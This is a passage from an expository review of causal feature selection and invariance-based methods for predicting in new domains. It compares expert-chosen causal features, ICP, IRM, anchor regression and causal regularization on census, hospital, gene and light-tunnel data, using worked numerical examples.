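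The strict lists are very short, with four or five features in half of the tasks. For death in hospital, the list is age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, and it leaves out everything about how ill the patient is. The worst-case guarantee requires a complete set of parents, so it does not apply to such a list. Nastl and Hardt accepted the risk of missing parents when they defined the strict category, and they added the arguably causal set to cover them.

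The advantage of using all features is much less clear when the comparison is with the larger set of possible causes. The two sets had statistically indistinguishable shift gaps in 15 of 16 tasks. They also differ by four features or fewer in seven tasks, and by only one for sepsis and childhood lead exposure. Most of the evidence is therefore against using only a short list of features that are certain to be causes. Only a little of it concerns the features outside a generous list of possible causes.

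The anti-causal features test the theory more directly because, under the theory, an analyst should drop them. Five tasks have such features. Used alone, they predicted no better than a constant in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. For unemployment, they include weeks worked in the past year and usual weekly hours. Losing a job presumably reduces both in every region and social group, so they resemble the stable symptom in the earlier calculations.

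### How much the accuracies can reveal

"Up to error bars" means only that no causal set did significantly better than all features. It doesn't mean that all features did significantly better on every task. Some tasks could hardly have shown a difference between the feature sets. For diabetes and unemployment, accuracies in the new domain span only about one percentage point, even with the constant prediction included. For childhood lead exposure, the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies among positive and negative cases) stays near 50% in the new domain whichever features are used, which is no better than guessing. The spread is closer to 20 points for income and voting, so tasks like these provide more of the evidence.

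Accuracy also misses changes in risk that do not cross 50%. Suppose patients of a certain kind have a 5% risk of dying in the training hospitals and a 30% risk in the new one. The best yes-or-no prediction is still "no", so a classifier can still have the best possible accuracy while a doctor who relies on its estimated risk is badly misled. Nastl and Hardt repeated their comparison with balanced accuracy and reached the same conclusions, but balanced accuracy does not measure whether the predicted risks are correct either.

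*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction models* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that combined models from several healthcare databases. Combining the models made them better at telling high-risk from low-risk patients in a database not used to develop them, but the predicted risks there were still poorly calibrated.

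Nastl and Hardt suggest an explanation for their results that depends on measuring performance by classification error. They write that if every domain is a positive reweighting of every other, the best classifier in one domain is the best in all of them. In general, this requires weights that depend only on the features, because weights that also depend on the target can move the probability of a positive label given the features across 50%, which changes the best prediction. With weights that depend only on the features, the domains differ only by covariate shift, and the analyst has no reason to drop any features.

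### When an algorithm chooses the features

The features an expert calls causes can be quite different from those that pass an invariance test. An expert may list a true cause whose effect varies between states, which a test would reject. A test may accept a symptom that every hospital records in the same way, which an expert looking for causes would leave out. The result in 16 of 16 tasks is therefore about expert judgement, and the study contains much less evidence about invariance tests.

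Nastl and Hardt ran ICP on six tasks, and it returned parents in only one. Those parents predicted about as well as the strictly causal features and worse than the arguably causal ones. Two older algorithms, PC and FCI, infer a causal graph from patterns of conditional independence. PC returned parents in four of 14 tasks and FCI in one. PC classified weeks worked as a cause of unemployment, although they are plainly an effect.

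Large survey samples could explain ICP's empty results, and so could state laws that act directly on outcomes such as health coverage. An analyst who gets an empty result at least knows that something is wrong, but she is left without a model.

A passing set would not always be informative either. In the income task, the arguably causal features include the state where a person lives, which determines the census division and hence the domain. Any set with that feature passes automatically, so the analyst learns nothing from the pass about the New England states, which are absent from the training data.

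IRM, VREx and three related causal training methods did not improve on standard models with the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where they could be run. Their accuracy was typically between that of standard models with the strict list of causal features and those with the longer list of arguably causal ones.

Nastl and Hardt also ran a robustness check that applies to feature selection in general. For 14 tasks, they compared 500 random subsets of the features with the full set. A few subsets in the ASSISTments task did significantly better than the full set in the new domain, but none did in the other tasks. The check could easily miss a benefit that depends on dropping several particular features together, since the 25 diabetes features alone have more than 33 million subsets. But it should detect a single harmful feature, because many of the random subsets leave that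 feature out.

Comparing subsets of features with the full set revealed a harmful feature in data from ASSISTments, an online learning tool. The task is to predict whether a pupil solves a problem at the first attempt. Some models lost more than 25 points of accuracy at the new schools. Every subset that beat the full set lacked one feature, the skill that the problem tests, such as rounding.

The skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, since some skills are harder than others. Nastl and Hardt call the result an oddity and don't explain it. One possible explanation is that schools teach skills in different years, so the same problem is easy at one school and hard at another. A stability test on several schools might have detected this, but an expert's list of causes would still have included the skill, as theirs did.

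### The objection that the causal features were unstable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that these results do not count against causal theory. They examined plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show the concept shift in each feature. They picked three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full feature sets: income, public health coverage and voting.

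Nastl and Hardt had labelled many of the features that shifted most as causal or arguably causal. For income, these included place of birth and race. For health coverage, they included age, personal income, and difficulties with memory or sight. Many features outside the causal sets hardly shifted. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders, and that a model with all features did better because it could use the stable non-causal ones.

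They add a simulation in which

$$Y = aX + s\,b^\top R + \varepsilon,$$

where $X$ is the causal feature, $R$ is a vector of features they call non-causal, and $s = 1$ in training. If $s$ is still 1 in the test data, a regression on all features wins. If $s = -1$, a regression on $X$ alone wins.

If $X$ and $R$ are independent, $b^\top R$ has variance $v$ and the noise has variance 1, then the model with all features has error $1 + (1-s)^2 v$ and the model with $X$ alone has error $1 + s^2 v$. With $v = 1$, the model with $X$ alone has error 2 both when nothing changes ($s = 1$) and after the reversal ($s = -1$), while the error of the model with all features rises from 1 to 5. The model with $X$ alone has the lower error only if $s$ is below one half, so the relationship has to lose more than half its strength.

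But $R$ determines the target in this equation in the same way as $X$ does, so if the equation is read as structural, $R$ is a cause too. The simulation shows the value of dropping features whose relationship to the target changes, and the result would be the same whether or not those features were causes.

The plots are also limited evidence that stability explains the results. A true cause, considered alone, can have an unstable relationship with the target because other causes may shift, as with age in the earlier example of tar and cigarettes. A feature may also show no concept shift because it is unrelated to the target. Showing that stability explains the results would require selecting the stable features in these datasets and retraining the models on them, but Machlanski and colleagues retrained no models on the real data.

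They also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking a feature's stability before putting it in the causal set. An analyst could run this check across training domains, but half of the tasks have only one training domain. She would need labels from the new domain to measure a feature's shift into it.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory" and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. They point out that social scientists never expected causal relationships to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California. Machlanski and colleagues have identified features that probably violate the assumptions. Neither finding helps an analyst who plans to use an expert's list, because a carefully made list contained the unstable features.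 The instability could have come from a hidden confounder of the kind Reddy and colleagues describe or from a real difference in the mechanism.

### Whether a benchmark can show a benefit

Dropping a feature can improve accuracy in a new domain only if relying on it causes errors there. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows how strongly a comparison depends on this, using a dataset of coloured digits. The colour goes with the correct label in 90% of the images in one domain and 80% in another. In the third domain, it goes with the wrong label in 90% of the images.

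A classifier that used only colour would be right in 90%, 80% and 10% of cases in the three domains. Suppose another classifier uses only shape and is right 75% of the time in every domain. It is less accurate than the colour classifier in the first two domains but 65 points more accurate in the third. If a benchmark contained only domains like the first two, colour would look like the better feature, however many such domains it had.

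In the paper's experiments, the baseline methods did well in the first two domains and badly in the reversed one. Adding a domain in which colour was still helpful, with a strength of 70%, left the worst accuracy far below the typical accuracy. The worst accuracy came much closer to the rest after adding a domain in which colour was misleading in 80% of images. Once the training data include a reversal, models trained in the ordinary way also learn to rely less on colour. A benchmark can therefore fail to show the benefit of an invariance method if its test data contain no reversal or its training data already contain one.

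Machlanski and colleagues make a similar point about tabular data, where a small shift may not be enough to cancel the advantage of a non-causal feature. Likewise, in Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in a new domain only after a strong shift. Their 16 tasks therefore provide little evidence about what happens after a reversal. They are still a fair guide when the new domain differs from the original data about as much as New England differs from the rest of the United States.

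Nastl and Hardt name two medical cases in which they think causal reasoning could help. In the first, researchers used records from 78 hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients had a low enough risk of dying to be treated at home. Patients with a history of asthma died less often because hospitals sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. A model that learned this association would recommend home treatment for asthmatics, who would then lose the care that had protected them.

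In the second case, a hospital replaced its clinical record system in 2008. Models trained on the raw records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the change. Models held up well when researchers first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity into one clinical concept. This improvement came from defining the features better and did not require anyone to decide which features were causes.

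### Interventions on genes

Gene experiments are closer to the theory's setting because researchers deliberately disturb one variable at a time. However, ICP's results on the yeast data are about discovering causes, not prediction error under a new gene deletion.

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, measured prediction error. Their method keeps every feature in a linear model and adds a penalty based on how the data differ between two environments. They used measurements of single human retinal cells from the RPE1 line and predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others. One training environment held 11,485 cells with no gene targeted. The other held 1,120 cells, each with one gene targeted from among four of the nine predictors. The test data were 417 interventions not used in training.

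When Berarducci and colleagues used all the training cells, ordinary least squares had lower error than the penalised model in 75.3% of the new environments. Most differences were small, but the penalised model made larger improvements in a few environments. When they trained on only 100 cells from each environment, least squares had lower error in 95 of the 417 new environments (22.8%), and the penalised model sharply reduced some of the largest errors.

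The paper suggests that least squares did well on the full data because many test environments resembled the training data. By its approximate classification, 121 of them did. But this similarity explains only part of the success, because least squares won in 314 environments, including at least 193 of the other 296.

The theory also does not guarantee that the method will win in most environments. A worst-case method can do slightly worse in most environments and still be worthwhile if it avoids the largest errors, and both versions of the experiment show some of this pattern. On the full data, however, the same classification placed 219 of the 417 environments outside the range of shifts that the penalty was meant to cover, so the worst-case guarantee did not apply to more than half of them.

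The result with 100 cells may have little to do with invariance. Least squares is unreliable in small samples, and many kinds of penalty can make it more stable. Berarducci and colleagues compared their method only with least squares, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit came from penalising differences between environments or whether any sensible penalty would have helped as much. A comparison with ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients, would have been informative. The experiment also covers only one target gene.

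An invariance method may also fail on test data that contain an intervention if the training data contain no similar one. Anchor regression lost its advantage for this reason in Kostin et al.'s gene-expression test.

### A machine with known causes

Researchers rarely know the true causes in real data. Berarducci and colleagues therefore also used a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose causal graph is known. It contains a coloured lamp, small LEDs, polarising filters and sensors. The target was the infrared light at one sensor. Five of the 17 available features are its direct causes: the red, green and blue settings of the lamp and the brightness of two nearby LEDs.

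The data contain 53 environments with 1,000 measurements each, and each of the 1,378 pairs of environments served as a separate training set. Cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on part of the training data and checking on the rest) selected a penalty above zero for 857 pairs. For the others it selected zero, which makes the method identical to least squares. The researchers then tested which features had a significant effect in each fitted model.

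| Average over the 857 pairs | Least squares | Penalised model |
|---|---|---|
| True causes found, out of 5 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| Other features wrongly flagged, out of 12 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Share of flagged features that are true causes | 44.0% | 47.5% |

The penalty removed an average of about half a false positive per model, but more than half of the flagged features were still false positives. Berarducci and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-12}$ for this reduction. This probably overstates the certainty, because each environment appears in 52 of the 1,378 pairs, so the results are not independent.

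The tunnel is also an easy case for ordinary regression because none of the other variables is an effect of the infrared reading, so a model cannot use such an effect to predict it. The experiment measures how well each method identifies causes but does not compare prediction errors.

### Intensive care in nine databases

The hospital data most resemble the analyst's problem. Ploddi and colleagues searched for methods that help clinical prediction models work in new populations. They kept 18 of 1,761 articles and called for more comparisons on real data. They also noted that developers of clinical models rarely use these methods.

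Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) report a large comparison of this kind in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They combined nine intensive care databases from the United States, Europe and China, with 400,000 patients and 10 million observations. The tasks were to predict circulatory failure within eight hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and future blood levels of lactate and creatinine, which are used to diagnose these two conditions.

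Londschien and colleagues used anchor regression and a version of it based on boosted trees. Both methods keep all the features and penalise average errors that differ between databases. The team built 100 to 200 features per task from the variables that earlier studies had found most useful for prediction, without trying to separate causes from effects.

They expected three databases to be the hardest targets and, in most experiments, left them out of training:

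- a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago, with sparser records than the rest;
- a children's hospital in China, which has very few measurements of average blood pressure;
- another Chinese hospital, whose database covers only patients with a suspected infection.

The penalty improved predictions in new databases, and the gains were largest for the databases least like the training data, as the theory predicts. The result is notable because an earlier study had found that many other methods for new domains offered little benefit over simple baselines in intensive care.

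The databases differ in many respects, which makes the cause of the improvement hard to identify. The children's hospital differs from the training data in patient age, country, equipment and recorded measurements. Londschien and colleagues give treatment policy as an example of a difference that could matter. Drugs that raise blood pressure do so everywhere, but their association with death depends on how ill a patient has to be before doctors prescribe them. A model that treats the prescription as a sign of severe illness will be wrong in a hospital that prescribes more freely. The penalty should reduce the model's reliance on that sign, provided the training hospitals differ in their policies.

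Anchor regression assumes that no other variable in the model influences the environment label. Londschien and colleagues report that the method also appeared robust when this assumption failed, as it did in the earlier example of hospital wards, where severity influenced the label.

The paper's advice, however, depends on how many labelled patients the new hospital can supply. With very few, it recommends using the external model unchanged. With more, it recommends refitting that model to the local patients. Once there are enough local patients, it finds that a model trained on them alone is best and the external data add nothing.

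### What the successes have in common

| Study | Shift between environments | Treatment of features | Compared with all features and no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nastl and Hardt | Regions, social groups, schools | Experts exclude non-causes | No significant gain in any of 16 tasks |
| Berarducci and colleagues, RPE1, full data | Interventions on genes | Penalty, all features kept | Lower error in about 25% of new environments |
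| Berarducci and colleagues, RPE1, 100 cells per environment | Interventions on genes | Penalty, all features kept | Lower error in about 77% of new environments |
| Londschien and colleagues | Hospitals, countries, age groups | Penalty, all features kept | Gains, largest in the most dissimilar databases |

None of the successes came from excluding features. The hospital results support a different procedure, so they do not contradict Nastl and Hardt. But keeping all the features and adding a penalty is not enough, since IRM and VREx do that and did not help on the tabular tasks. Part of the reason may be that IRM is hard to optimise, while anchor regression for a linear model has a single best solution that is easy to compute.

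The size of the shift is the more likely explanation. In the hospital data, the penalty helped most where the new patients differed most from the old ones, and in the gene data, its largest gains came in a few environments. Nastl and Hardt's domains mostly differ in the kind of people they contain, and a relationship such as that between hours worked and unemployment still holds under that kind of change.

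The training data also differ. The intensive care models could learn from six databases with different equipment and treatment policies, and a new hospital would probably differ in similar ways. Half of the tabular tasks had only one training domain, so no method could learn from the training data what varies between domains.

An analyst moving a model to a similar hospital thus has little reason to drop any feature that predicts well. If the new hospital treats or records patients very differently, and the training hospitals differ from each other in the same respects, the intensive care results support using a penalty. None of these comparisons supports restricting the model to features that an expert is sure are causes.

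## Penalising instability instead of excluding features

The methods that helped in the intensive care and gene data kept every feature and added a penalty for instability. With such a penalty, the analyst doesn't have to decide whether the symptom is in or out. She minimises

$$\text{pooled error} \;+\; \text{strength} \times \text{instability},$$

where the instability term grows with the differences between training environments in the model's errors or predictions. At a strength of zero, the result is the pooled fit. As the strength increases, the result moves towards the most stable predictor the method can find, which is the causal predictor only under further assumptions.

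### A quarter of the weight on the symptom

In the model with a risk factor, a disease and a symptom, the causal predictor is $X_1$ and the pooled predictor is $(X_1+X_2)/2$. Predictors between these two have the form $(1-w)X_1 + wX_2$, with $w$ between 0 and 0.5. Their error is $(1-w)^2 + w^2$ if nothing changes, $1 + 2w^2$ if the symptom stops responding to the disease, and $2(1-w)^2 + w^2$ if the risk factor stops causing the disease.

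| Weight on the symptom | No change | Symptom's link vanishes | Risk factor's effect vanishes | Worse of the two failures | Average of the two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (causal) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.125 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 (pooled) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.13 |

If either failure could occur and the analyst cannot tell which, the predictor $0.75X_1 + 0.25X_2$ has a much lower worst-case error than either extreme. The weight on $X_2$ that minimises the worst-case error is about 0.27, which gives an error of 1.14.

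She has much less reason to compromise if she cares about average error. The pooled predictor has a slightly lower average error than the one with a weight of 0.25, and even the best weight, 0.4, improves on the pooled average by only 0.025. A compromise predictor also still relies partly on the symptom. If the symptom's response reverses ($s=-1$), the predictor with a weight of 0.25 has an error of 1.88, compared with 1 for the causal predictor and 3.5 for the pooled one.

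### Anchor regression

The analyst picked those weights by hand. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, derive them from the differences between environments. They call a variable that marks the source of these differences an anchor. Here the anchor is the hospital's label. Let $r = Y - Xb$ be the residual and $\bar r_E$ its average in hospital $E$, with all variables centred to have mean zero over the pooled data. Anchor regression solves

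$$\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r_E)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_E^{\,2}\big].$$

The term without $\gamma$ measures how much the errors vary among patients of the same hospital. The term with $\gamma$ measures how far the model's predictions are too high or too low on average for each hospital. At $\gamma = 1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the solution is the pooled fit. Larger values of $\gamma$ penalise hospital-wide errors more heavily.

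Suppose the risk factor, the disease and their link are the same in two equally large training hospitals, but one scores every symptom too high by 1 and the other too low by 1. For a predictor with weight $w$ on the symptom, the hospital-wide errors are $\pm w$, and the objective is

$$(1-w)^2 + w^2 + \gamma w^2,$$

which is smallest at $w = 1/(2+\gamma)$. In a new hospital whose scores are off by $t$, the error has the same form, with $t^2$ in place of $\gamma$. By minimising the objective, the analyst therefore minimises the worst error over all offsets with $t^2 \le \gamma$.

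| $\gamma$ | Weight on the symptom | Largest offset covered | Error at offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 3 | Offset 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooled) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 11.67 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 6.88 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 2.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.82 |
| No limit (causal) | 0 | Any | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unless the analyst has to prepare for unbounded offsets, giving the symptom some weight is always better in the worst case than dropping it. With $\gamma = 8$, the predictor beats the causal one at every offset up to about 4.2, three times the range for $\gamma = 2$. In *Anchor PCA*, Seiter, Fries and colleagues (2026) make the same trade-off when summarising many variables in a few, a task with no target, and call the hard version overly conservative if only mild shifts are likely.

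Rothenhäusler and his co-authors prove the general result for linear models. Their shifts add a value to one or more variables, and the change then passes to everything downstream. Let $M$ be the matrix of the anchor's effects on the variables and $v$ the new shift. The anchor regression objective equals the largest error over all shifts that satisfy

$$v v^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\, \mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\, M^\top,$$

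where $A$ is the anchor and $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. The new shift must therefore point in a direction in which the anchor already moved the variables during training, and its squared size may be at most $\gamma$ times as large as there. Even as $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the directions stay the same.

The theorem also requires the model's coefficients to stay fixed, so it does not cover a vanishing link. With $\gamma = 2$, anchor regression returns exactly the predictor $0.75X_1+0.25X_2$, but the theorem covers only offsets of up to 1.41. The predictor did well when a link vanished because it happens to spread its weight over both features.

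### Shifts in a confounder

The anchor may act on the target or on a hidden confounder, which ICP does not allow. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that the causal coefficients can then be a bad choice for prediction, no matter how strong the shift is.

The earlier example of alcohol, liver disease and unrecorded district wealth shows why. The true effect of alcohol is $+1$. With the hospital as the anchor, the slope is $-0.8$ at $\gamma = 1$, which is the pooled slope, and approaches $-1$ as $\gamma$ grows. At a slope of $-1$, wealth cancels out of the residual, so the error is 5 in every district. In a district two standard deviations richer than average, the error is 5.7 with the pooled slope and 145 with the causal slope.

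The most stable slope thus has the opposite sign to the causal effect. Anchor regression can be used for prediction, but its coefficients are not generally causal effects, however large $\gamma$ is. They converge to the causal effects as $\gamma$ grows if the anchor moves the features in enough different directions and is a valid instrument, meaning that it influences the target only through the features and has no link to the confounder.

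### A noisy record of the source of the shift

Sometimes the analyst has only an imprecise record of the source of the differences, such as technicians' estimates of how far off each symptom score was. In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) ask how much protection remains if she uses such a proxy as the anchor.

With a single source of variance 1, anchor regression covers shifts with a squared size of up to $\gamma$. With a proxy, the limit falls to

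$$1 + (\gamma - 1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true source. If half of the variance is noise, an analyst who sets $\gamma = 2$ is covered only up to 1.5. Setting $\gamma = 3$ would restore the intended limit, but she would need to know $\rho$, and data with one proxy generally do not reveal it. With several sources, the noise can also shrink the limit more in some directions than in others. No single $\gamma$ then makes up for it exactly, and a value large enough for the worst direction gives too much protection in the rest.

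A second proxy solves the problem if its noise is independent of the noise in the first. The two proxies are then correlated only because they share a source, so their covariance isolates the part that is not noise. Oberst and colleagues use this covariance to build a modified penalty with the same guarantee as recording the source itself. Both proxies must reflect every direction in which the source varies, but the analyst needs them only during training.

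### Causal regularization, step by step

When the anchor is a hospital label, anchor regression penalises only differences in average error between hospitals. If the symptom responds to the disease in one hospital but not in another, and every variable has the same mean in both, then every predictor has the same average error in both. The penalty is therefore zero, and anchor regression returns the pooled fit at every $\gamma$.

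The method of Berarducci and colleagues, whose results on gene and light-tunnel data appear above, compares mean squared errors instead. It uses two environments and works as follows:

1. For coefficients $\beta$, calculate the mean squared errors $R_1(\beta)$ and $R_2(\beta)$ in the two environments. Their sum is the pooled risk $R_+(\beta)$. Ordinary least squares minimises it, if both environments count equally.
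2. Take the risk difference $R_\Delta(\beta) = R_1(\beta) - R_2(\beta)$. It depends on $G_\Delta$, the difference between the environments in the features' second moments (averages of squares and products), and on $Z_\Delta$, the difference in the average products of features and target. Its slope is zero at the coefficients $\beta^\star$ that solve $G_\Delta \beta^\star = Z_\Delta$.
3. Make the difference convex. Minimising $R_\Delta$ directly would make no sense, because a predictor that is terrible in the second environment can make it hugely negative. So replace every negative eigenvalue of $G_\Delta$ with its absolute value, call the result $G_\Delta^+$, and use the penalty $R_\Delta^+(\beta) = (\beta-\beta^\star)^\top G_\Delta^+ (\beta - \beta^\star)$. It is never negative, and it is zero at $\beta^\star$.
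4. Minimise $\tfrac12 R_+(\beta) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2} R_\Delta^+(\beta)$.

The solution has a closed form:

$$\beta_\gamma = \big(G_+ + \gamma G_\Delta^+\big)^{-1}\big(Z_+ + \gamma G_\Delta^+ \beta^\star\big),$$

where $G_+$ and $Z_+$ are the sums over both environments of the same second moments and products. Here the pooled fit is at $\gamma = 0$, not at $\gamma = 1$ as in anchor regression, so an analyst cannot carry a value of $\gamma$ from one method to the other. As $\gamma$ grows, $\beta_\gamma$ approaches $\beta^\star$.

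This objective, too, equals a worst-case error. Write $M_e$ for the matrix of second moments of all the features and the target in environment $e$. The error of any linear predictor in $e$ is

$$R_e(\beta) = \begin{bmatrix}\beta \\ -1\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} M_e \begin{bmatrix}\beta \\ -1\end{bmatrix},$$

so an upper bound on the matrix is also an upper bound on the error. Berarducci and her co-authors define the class of covered environments by such a bound,

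$$M_e \preceq \tfrac12 M_+ + \tfrac{\gamma}{2} M_\Delta^+,$$

with $M_+$ the sum of the two training matrices and $M_\Delta^+$ the matrix that yields the penalty. A normal distribution whose second moments equal the bound attains the worst case. The proof needs only finite second moments. It does not assume a causal graph, a linear mechanism or an undisturbed target.

Because its assumptions are weak, the theorem gives no reason to expect a new hospital to belong to the class. The analyst can check part of the condition for membership without labels, because the second moments of the new hospital's features must stay below the corresponding block of the bound. The rest of the condition depends on the target, so checking it requires labels.

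Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, proved an earlier version under stricter conditions. One environment had to be undisturbed, the system had to be linear, and nothing could shift the target directly. Under these conditions, the method's limit was the vector of causal coefficients, provided the other environment disturbed the features in every direction.

### A robust predictor that relies on a child

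Berarducci and her co-authors show what happens without the restriction on the target. In their example, a hidden variable $H$ influences both $X_1$ and the target, and $X_2$ is a child of the target:

$$X_1 = H + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + H + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = -Y + \varepsilon_2.$$

All the noise terms and $H$ have variance 1. The second environment adds random shifts to all three equations, and the shift to the target has mean 3 and variance 4. The causal coefficients are $(1, 0)$, but the estimated limit of the penalised fit is $(0.44, -0.92)$, so the most stable predictor relies mainly on the child.

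Under these equations, the causal predictor has an error of 2 in the undisturbed environment and 15 in the other, where the shift in the target adds directly to its error. The limit has errors of about 1.1 and 2.3, because when the target shifts, its child shifts with it and corrects the prediction, just as the symptom did when the risk factor lost its effect.

The same example shows that the guarantee can fail to cover a training environment. At $\beta^\star$ the penalty is zero, so the worst-case error over the class is the mean of the two training errors, whatever the value of $\gamma$. With the estimate taken as $\beta^\star$, that mean is about 1.7, but the error in the disturbed training environment is 2.3, so that environment lies outside the covered class at every $\gamma$. The guarantee excludes the training environment with the larger error whenever the two errors at $\beta^\star$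 differ.

### When the stable limit predicts badly

Berarducci and her co-authors also prove that $\beta^\star$ is causal under three conditions. The target's mean given its parents must be linear in the parents and the same in both environments. The average product of each feature with the causal predictor's residual must also be the same in both environments. The third condition is that $G_\Delta$ is invertible, so the environments must differ in every direction of the features.

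An unstable symptom can break the condition on the residuals. Suppose the symptom in the disease model responds to the disease in one training hospital ($s=1$) but not in the other ($s=0$), and nothing else differs. Then

$$G_\Delta = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2\end{bmatrix}, \qquad Z_\Delta = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 2\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \beta^\star = \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The limit correctly drops the symptom but also doubles the weight on the risk factor. Its error is 2 in both hospitals, while the causal predictor's is 1 in both. The causal predictor is perfectly stable here but still incurs a penalty of 0.71, because the convexified penalty measures the distance from $\beta^\star$ rather than the difference in error between the hospitals.

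A moderate penalty does not cause this harm. At $\gamma = 1$ the coefficients are $(1.10, 0.25)$, with errors of 0.75 and 1.07. At $\gamma = 5$ they are $(1.52, 0.15)$, with errors of 1.19 and 1.29, both higher than the causal predictor's. With enough data, a search for the invariant set with the lowest error would do better than this strong penalty, because it would select the risk factor alone and fit its weight without a penalty.

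### Choosing the strength of the penalty

In the theorems, $\gamma$ is the size of the shifts that the analyst wants to protect against. The training data do not contain this number, and some of the usual methods for estimating it from them give values that are too high, while others give values that are too low.

Ordinary cross-validation picks the penalty strength with the lowest error on held-out records from the same environments. Since the pooled fit has the lowest error for that mix of environments, it will favour little or no penalty, except where a penalty happens to reduce noise in a small sample. Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, describes a similar difficulty with a different method, also called causal regularization. He uses data from only one environment and applies ridge regression or the lasso to reduce the influence of hidden confounders on the coefficients. Held-out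 records contain the same confounding as the rest, so he calls cross-validation "pointless" for this purpose and instead estimates the strength of the confounding, under strong assumptions.

Berarducci and her co-authors also hold out records, but they choose the $\gamma$ with the smallest held-out instability, $R_\Delta^+$. With unlimited data, that instability is smallest at $\beta^\star$, so the procedure would always select the largest $\gamma$ available. In two of their simulations it selected 30, the largest value they tried. It selects a smaller value only when $\beta^\star$ is hard to estimate, as they acknowledge. The selected $\gamma$ therefore reflects the precision of the estimate and carries no information about future shifts.

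The consequence appears in their gene data, where the procedure selected $\gamma = 1.93$ with all the training cells but 0.28 with 100 cells from each environment. The new environments, and so the shifts to prepare for, were the same both times. The stronger penalty went with the larger sample, where least squares usually did better anyway. In the model with the vanishing symptom, the same rule would give an analyst with plenty of data the coefficients $(2, 0)$ and twice the causal predictor's error.

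Kania and Wit write that, for anchor regression, analysts should ideally choose $\gamma$ using subject-matter knowledge of the largest future shift. Suppose symptom scores in the training hospitals were off by 1 in either direction, and a nurse who knows the new clinic thinks they could be off by 2 there. The squared offset is four times as large, so the analyst sets $\gamma = 4$, which gives the symptom a weight of one sixth. The resulting predictor's error at an offset of 2 is 0.83, compared with 1 for both the pooled and the causal predictor. If the nurse is wrong and the new clinic's scores are accurate, its error is 0.72, compared with 0.56 for the pooled predictor.

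### A separate penalty for each feature

Anchor regression and causal regularization penalise the predictor as a whole. Gu and colleagues penalise each feature according to its own instability:

$$\min_\beta \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} \mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - \beta^\top X^e)^2\big] + \gamma \sum_j w_j\,|\beta_j|.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of training environments. The weight $w_j$ is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between environments when the model includes feature $j$. The analyst calculates the weights before fitting the model. A stable feature has a small weight and keeps most of its coefficient, while an unstable one has to improve the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty.

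Because the penalty uses absolute values, it can remove a feature entirely. Suppose the risk factor has a penalty weight of 0 and the symptom a penalty weight of 1, and the pooled data follow the disease model with both links intact. The best coefficient for the symptom is then $(2-\gamma)/4$ for $\gamma$ up to 2, which gives 0.5 at $\gamma = 0$ and 0.25 at $\gamma = 1$, and it is exactly zero for larger $\gamma$. In anchor regression, the symptom's coefficient is $1/(2+\gamma)$, which shrinks as $\gamma$ grows but never reaches zero. The absolute-value penalty can therefore give an analyst a short list of features as well as a compromise.

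Gu and his co-authors motivate this approach with an example in which cows appear on grass and camels on sand in 95% of the images in one environment and 70% in the other. Because the percentage varies, a strict invariance method drops the background. That is the best choice for a new environment where the pattern never holds, but it discards useful information wherever the pattern holds in more than half of the images.

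The hard computational problem also reappears in calculating the weights. A parameter $k$ limits how much computation goes into them. With a small $k$, a large enough $\gamma$ still recovers the causal coefficients if the relationships among the features have a simple, low-dimensional structure. Without that structure, $k$ may have to grow to the total number of features, and the amount of computation again grows exponentially.

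How the analyst measures instability also affects which features the method penalises. In the earlier pair of hospitals where the symptom responded with strengths 1 and 1.1, weights based on changes in the coefficients would penalise the risk factor instead of the symptom. Gu and his co-authors base their weights on changes in the predictions.

### Directions that the training data never showed

All these penalties measure instability in the training environments. They do not penalise a feature that never varied there in a harmful way, and they may even shift weight to it from other features.

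Suppose the patients have two symptoms, and each score equals the severity of the disease plus noise with variance 1. The training hospitals score the first symptom too high or too low by 1, as before, and all score the second correctly. The new hospital scores the first correctly but the second too high by 3.

| Predictor | Weight on first symptom | Weight on second symptom | Error without a shift | Error in the new hospital |
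|---|---|---|---|---|
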